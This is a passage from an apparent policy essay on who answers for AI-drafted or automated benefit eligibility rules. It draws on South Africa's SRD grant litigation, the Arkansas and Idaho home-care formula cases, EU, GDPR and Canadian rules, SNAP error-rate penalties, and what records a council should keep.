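Only the council, as an institution, could have done all three things. It holds the register, decides whether to adopt the draft, and can change the rule and pay the people the rule missed. Placing the main duty on the council also helps the pensioner. Otherwise she would have to work out whether the fault lay in the resolution, the prompt or the model before she could ask anyone to correct it. If the vendor was at fault, the council can recover the cost under their contract. The judge in the humanities grants case similarly refused to let the US government blame ChatGPT.

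The others have narrower duties. Councillors answer for the priority and the budget, since no formula can make 200 grants cover 400 households. A vendor answers for software that does not meet the contract, and a developer answers for its claims about its model. Staff answer for carelessness or dishonesty in their own work.

A district council without a statistician could share one with its neighbours, or use a standard back-test offered by a national agency. Moving the duty to test rules to the vendor would not help much, because the vendor knows even less about what the councillors meant. A heavy duty might still drive small councils back to a clerk's untested guesswork, so the same duty should apply to rules written by hand. A lack of expertise is not always the problem. Kenya's health authority launched its model despite warnings from its own consultants.

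The formula in a drafted rule is short enough for councillors to read, but the supplier may still hide its instructions to the model, the model's version and the drafts it discarded. Secret instructions were one reason the researchers in the triage study could not explain ChatGPT Health's poor results. A council has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it can refuse to buy a tool whose supplier will not disclose this information.

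The hardest objection to answer is that an agency can accept the duty on paper and still blame its staff. Michigan uses AI to look for mistakes in applications for SNAP food assistance. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* quotes a state spokesperson: "The eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision." That assurance is reassuring only if specialists can tell when the software is wrong, and the Los Angeles caseworkers often could not. Michigan has not disclosed how often its tool wrongly flags a case, so its specialists may not know how far to trust it. An agency that makes staff responsible for each decision should at least give them the error rate, enough time to check, and permission to overrule the software.

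### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. It now pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to adults under 60 whose income is no more than 624 rand a month. People apply online. The social security agency, SASSA, then looks for their names in government databases, such as those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, and checks how much money has entered their bank accounts. The bank check treats deposits above the limit as proof that the applicant has enough to live on. The regulations called it a "proxy means test", although, unlike the usual kind, it has no weights and makes no prediction.

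In January 2025 the Gauteng High Court, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, held both the database check and the bank check unconstitutional. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and people could lose the grant because of records that no longer applied to them. The bank check, which SASSA had called a blunt instrument in its own reports, counted every deposit as income, including money an applicant was only holding for someone else.

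Judge Leonard Twala concluded that the government kept using the automated checks to save money. More than 18.3 million people had insufficient means, but the government had budgeted for 10.5 million. Approvals had fallen from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when new regulations required everyone to apply online. The same regulations lowered the income limit from 595 to 350 rand, so the fall does not show how many people the online process or the checks excluded.

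Twala held that only the minister of social development could set the scheme's policy and make its regulations. The finance minister had to agree to the spending, but could not prescribe regulations to keep the number of recipients down. Twala also called it absurd for the government to argue that applicants should keep their details in its databases up to date, because the databases belonged to the government. The department and SASSA had left much of the defence to the Treasury, and in Twala's words had "totally abdicated their responsibilities in these proceedings".

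He quoted an earlier Constitutional Court judgment that requires a government defending a policy on social rights to disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice. A council that had kept only its final formula would struggle to meet that requirement.

In the ruling, Twala ordered the government to accept applications at SASSA's offices, let people submit new evidence when they appealed, and draw up a plan to raise the grant and the income limit. The ruling does not outlaw automation. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), reads it as requiring governments to monitor automated decisions for compliance with the constitution.

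The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, lawyers for the department and SASSA said that about 15 million people were on the system, that human checks would lead to "administrative paralysis", and that people whom the databases wrongly excluded could appeal. Jason Brickhill, for the organisations that brought the case, replied that a government which wants fewer recipients should openly change the criteria. This is a good reply, because voters can debate a lower income limit, unlike a database error, but it leaves open how to check 15 million people quickly.

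*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled as of 25 November. Officials have put the policy meant to replace the SRD grant on hold until the court rules. The High Court's findings could still be overturned.

### Home-care formulas in Arkansas and Idaho

Two American states lost court cases over formulas that decided how much help disabled people received. Neither formula came from a language model.

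In Arkansas, nurses used to judge how many hours of care each person needed at home. In 2016 the state's human services department replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups and gave each group a set number of hours. Many severely disabled people lost hours without a clear explanation. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order blocking the algorithm, because the department had probably not given the public proper notice. A trial judge struck the rule down the following year. During the litigation, it emerged that a vendor's software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and given hundreds of people the wrong hours.

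Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, until a federal court ordered it to. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the court held that the state had violated the constitutional right to due process. The state had discarded most of the records it collected and based the formula on unreliable data, and people had no fair way to challenge their budgets.

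In both cases the state had to answer for the formula, even where a vendor had made the mistake or the state claimed the formula was secret. The cases are a limited guide for the council because the plaintiffs were losing care they already received under Medicaid. American due process protects such people much better than it protects somebody applying for one of 200 grants to which nobody has a legal right.

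### European and Canadian rules

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant and withdraw them. One example on the European Commission's help page *Essential Services* is a system that shares out limited hours of home care. Developers of high-risk systems must test and document them. Public bodies that use them must, among other things, assess the effect on fundamental rights and assign competent people to oversee the systems.

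An amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A national law can permit such decisions if it includes safeguards. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An agency therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a clerk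 approve whatever the score recommends. In 2025 the same court held that a company cannot refuse an explanation just by citing trade secrets, because a court or regulator has to weigh the secret against the person's rights.

The Canadian Treasury Board's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes a senior official answerable. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another person the department's head names, must assess the system's impact before use, publish the assessment, and make sure people receive an explanation and a way to contest decisions. The requirements increase with the expected impact. The directive binds federal departments but not provinces or town councils.

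### When a model drafts the rule and a spreadsheet applies it

Suppose the council is in the EU. An official asks a general-purpose chatbot to turn "help the most vulnerable families first" into a formula, then copies it into a spreadsheet, which ranks the 1,000 households. The chatbot receives no data about applicants, and the spreadsheet applies the formula without any machine learning. Do the duties in the AI Act apply to either?

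The spreadsheet is probably outside the Act, which requires an AI system to be able to infer from its input how to generate outputs. Privacy World's *The reAIlity of what an AI system is* (2025) and Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system*, two summaries of the official guidance by lawyers, report that ordinary spreadsheets do not qualify. Hogan Lovells adds that linear regression is generally excluded too, so even a conventional PMT might fall outside the Act.

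The program is arguably an AI system because a chatbot wrote its rule. The Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission accepts that inference may take place while a system is being built and need not continue once it is in use. But if copying a chatbot's formula into a program made it an AI system, so would much of the code that programmers now write with AI, which the legislators are unlikely to have intended. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, criticises the guidance as unclear, and this case supports that criticism.

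The chatbot is an AI system, but drafting criteria may not count as assessing people's eligibility. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe the assessment of eligibility as generally based on "pre-defined criteria", which suggests that writing the criteria is a separate, earlier step. None of the guidelines' benefits examples covers a system that drafts criteria.

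Two examples from other fields suggest opposite answers. In recruitment, the Commission would exempt an AI tool that only writes a job description from a recruiter's list of qualifications, but a tool that works out the qualifications from a general description of the job is high-risk. By analogy, a model that puts the councillors' own points into code would be exempt, while one that chooses the points would not. In life insurance, however, a tool that helps design products is outside the high-risk category because it does not assess individual customers, even though its output may set the framework for what customers can buy.

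The council's case is more like the recruitment example in substance, since in both the model turns a vague aim into requirements that decide who succeeds. Legally, it is closer to the insurance example, because the benefits and insurance categories concern the assessment of individual people, while the recruitment category extends to preparatory steps. The council's use of the chatbot may well fall outside the high-risk rules as currently worded. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, so the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

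Responsibility could also depend on the chatbot's terms of use. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its developer markets it for every kind of task without clearly excluding high-risk uses. If the developer does exclude them and a council official uses the system for one anyway, the council may take on the developer's duties. But this would happen only if drafting the rule counted as a high-risk use.

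Other laws depend much less on the technology.

| Law | What brings a scheme under it | Does it cover the spreadsheet? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An AI system meant to assess eligibility | Probably not, though it may cover the chatbot |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision made solely by automated processing | Yes, unless staff genuinely review the result |
| Canadian directive | Technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement | Very likely, in a federal department |
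| South African constitution | Unreasonable limits on access to social assistance | Yes |
| US due process and state rulemaking law | Loss of a benefit to which people are entitled, or a new rule without proper notice | Yes, in those situations |

The AI Act does leave a gap, but the gap is much smaller in the law as a whole. A rejected household in the EU could use the GDPR to ask how the formula worked. It would have more difficulty finding out how the council came to adopt the formula, because the chatbot produced it without processing anyone's personal data. Legislators could close this gap by requiring agencies to document and test any scoring rule for essential benefits, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Such a requirement would also cover formulas like those in Arkansas and Idaho.

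### How food aid penalties affect refusals

An agency with a clear legal duty may still have a financial reason to look for only one kind of mistake. The US government has historically paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but a 2025 law will require most states to pay a share that rises with their payment error rate: 5% of benefits if the rate is at least 6%, 10% if it is at least 8%, and 15% if it is at least 10%. Blake gives a national error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025 and reports a Brookings estimate that 35 states could have to contribute.

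The payment error rate combines overpayments and underpayments to households that receive benefits. Wrongful denials count only towards the separate rate for refused cases, which does not affect a state's share of the costs.

Suppose a state pays out $1 billion a year in benefits, $102 million of it in error. Its error rate is 10.2%, so it owes 15% of the benefits, or $150 million. It then demands so much paperwork from people with irregular earnings that households receiving a total of $50 million drop out. Their benefits are hard to calculate and had accounted for $15 million of the errors. The remaining errors are $87 million out of $950 million, or 9.2%, so the state now owes 10%, or $95 million. This saves it $55 million. The error rate does not count the eligible families it turned away.

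No one has shown that states are doing this deliberately, but several are buying software to reduce the error rate that costs them money. Michigan's tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in possible payment errors, or about $9 a case. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS, which reports that the system helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments. Nevada says the system has not caused wrongful denials or delays, but an agency would have to recheck a random sample of refused applicants to know.

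Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in two years using MiDAS, its earlier fraud detection system. When the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, it found that 93% did not involve fraud.

The equivalent danger for the council is a rule that favours households whose poverty is easy to document over poor people with irregular work or no papers. Whoever funds the grants can reduce that danger by paying for visits to rejected households as well as recipients.

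### What the record should contain

A council that keeps only the formula cannot explain the rule years later. Its records should let an outsider reconstruct how the council got from its priority to a list of names.

| Item | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Priority statement, with any definitions | Whether the rule followed the stated aim |
| Full prompt, including the vendor's instructions | Who introduced each preference |
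| Model, version and settings | Whether an error might affect other drafts or agencies |
| Rejected drafts and the reasons for rejecting them | Who would have received grants under another rule |
| Changes that officials made by hand | Which choices came from the model and which from staff |
| Test results, with errors by group | What the council knew when it adopted the rule |
| Named approver, date and reasons | Who had the authority to refuse |

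The council needs to save the model's output, the test results and a copy of the test data as well as the prompt, because the model may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone tries the prompt again.

Officials are more likely to delete the rejected drafts than any other part of the record. The drafts could embarrass the council by showing that 70 other households would have received grants under a different rule. But they are also the best evidence that the council considered alternatives, and a South African court would expect a government to explain the alternatives it considered. They could also help the council if they show that it rejected a draft with a lower overall error because that draft missed nearly all widows.

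If the council published the whole record, the test data could identify families, and applicants who knew the exact weights might adjust their answers. The council could instead publish most of the record, let an independent auditor see the rest, and tell each applicant which facts lowered their score. But keeping the weights secret can make decisions harder to contest. Kenyan households, for example, have struggled to contest bills without knowing which answers raised them.

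The approver should be senior enough to stop the scheme, and preferably not the person who wrote the prompt. A signature means little if the signer can't stop the scheme. For example, the letters ending the humanities grants carried the acting chair's name, although two outsiders had overruled the chair's written objections. In the council's case, the approver could be the chief executive, who can withhold the first payment until the test results are in the file.
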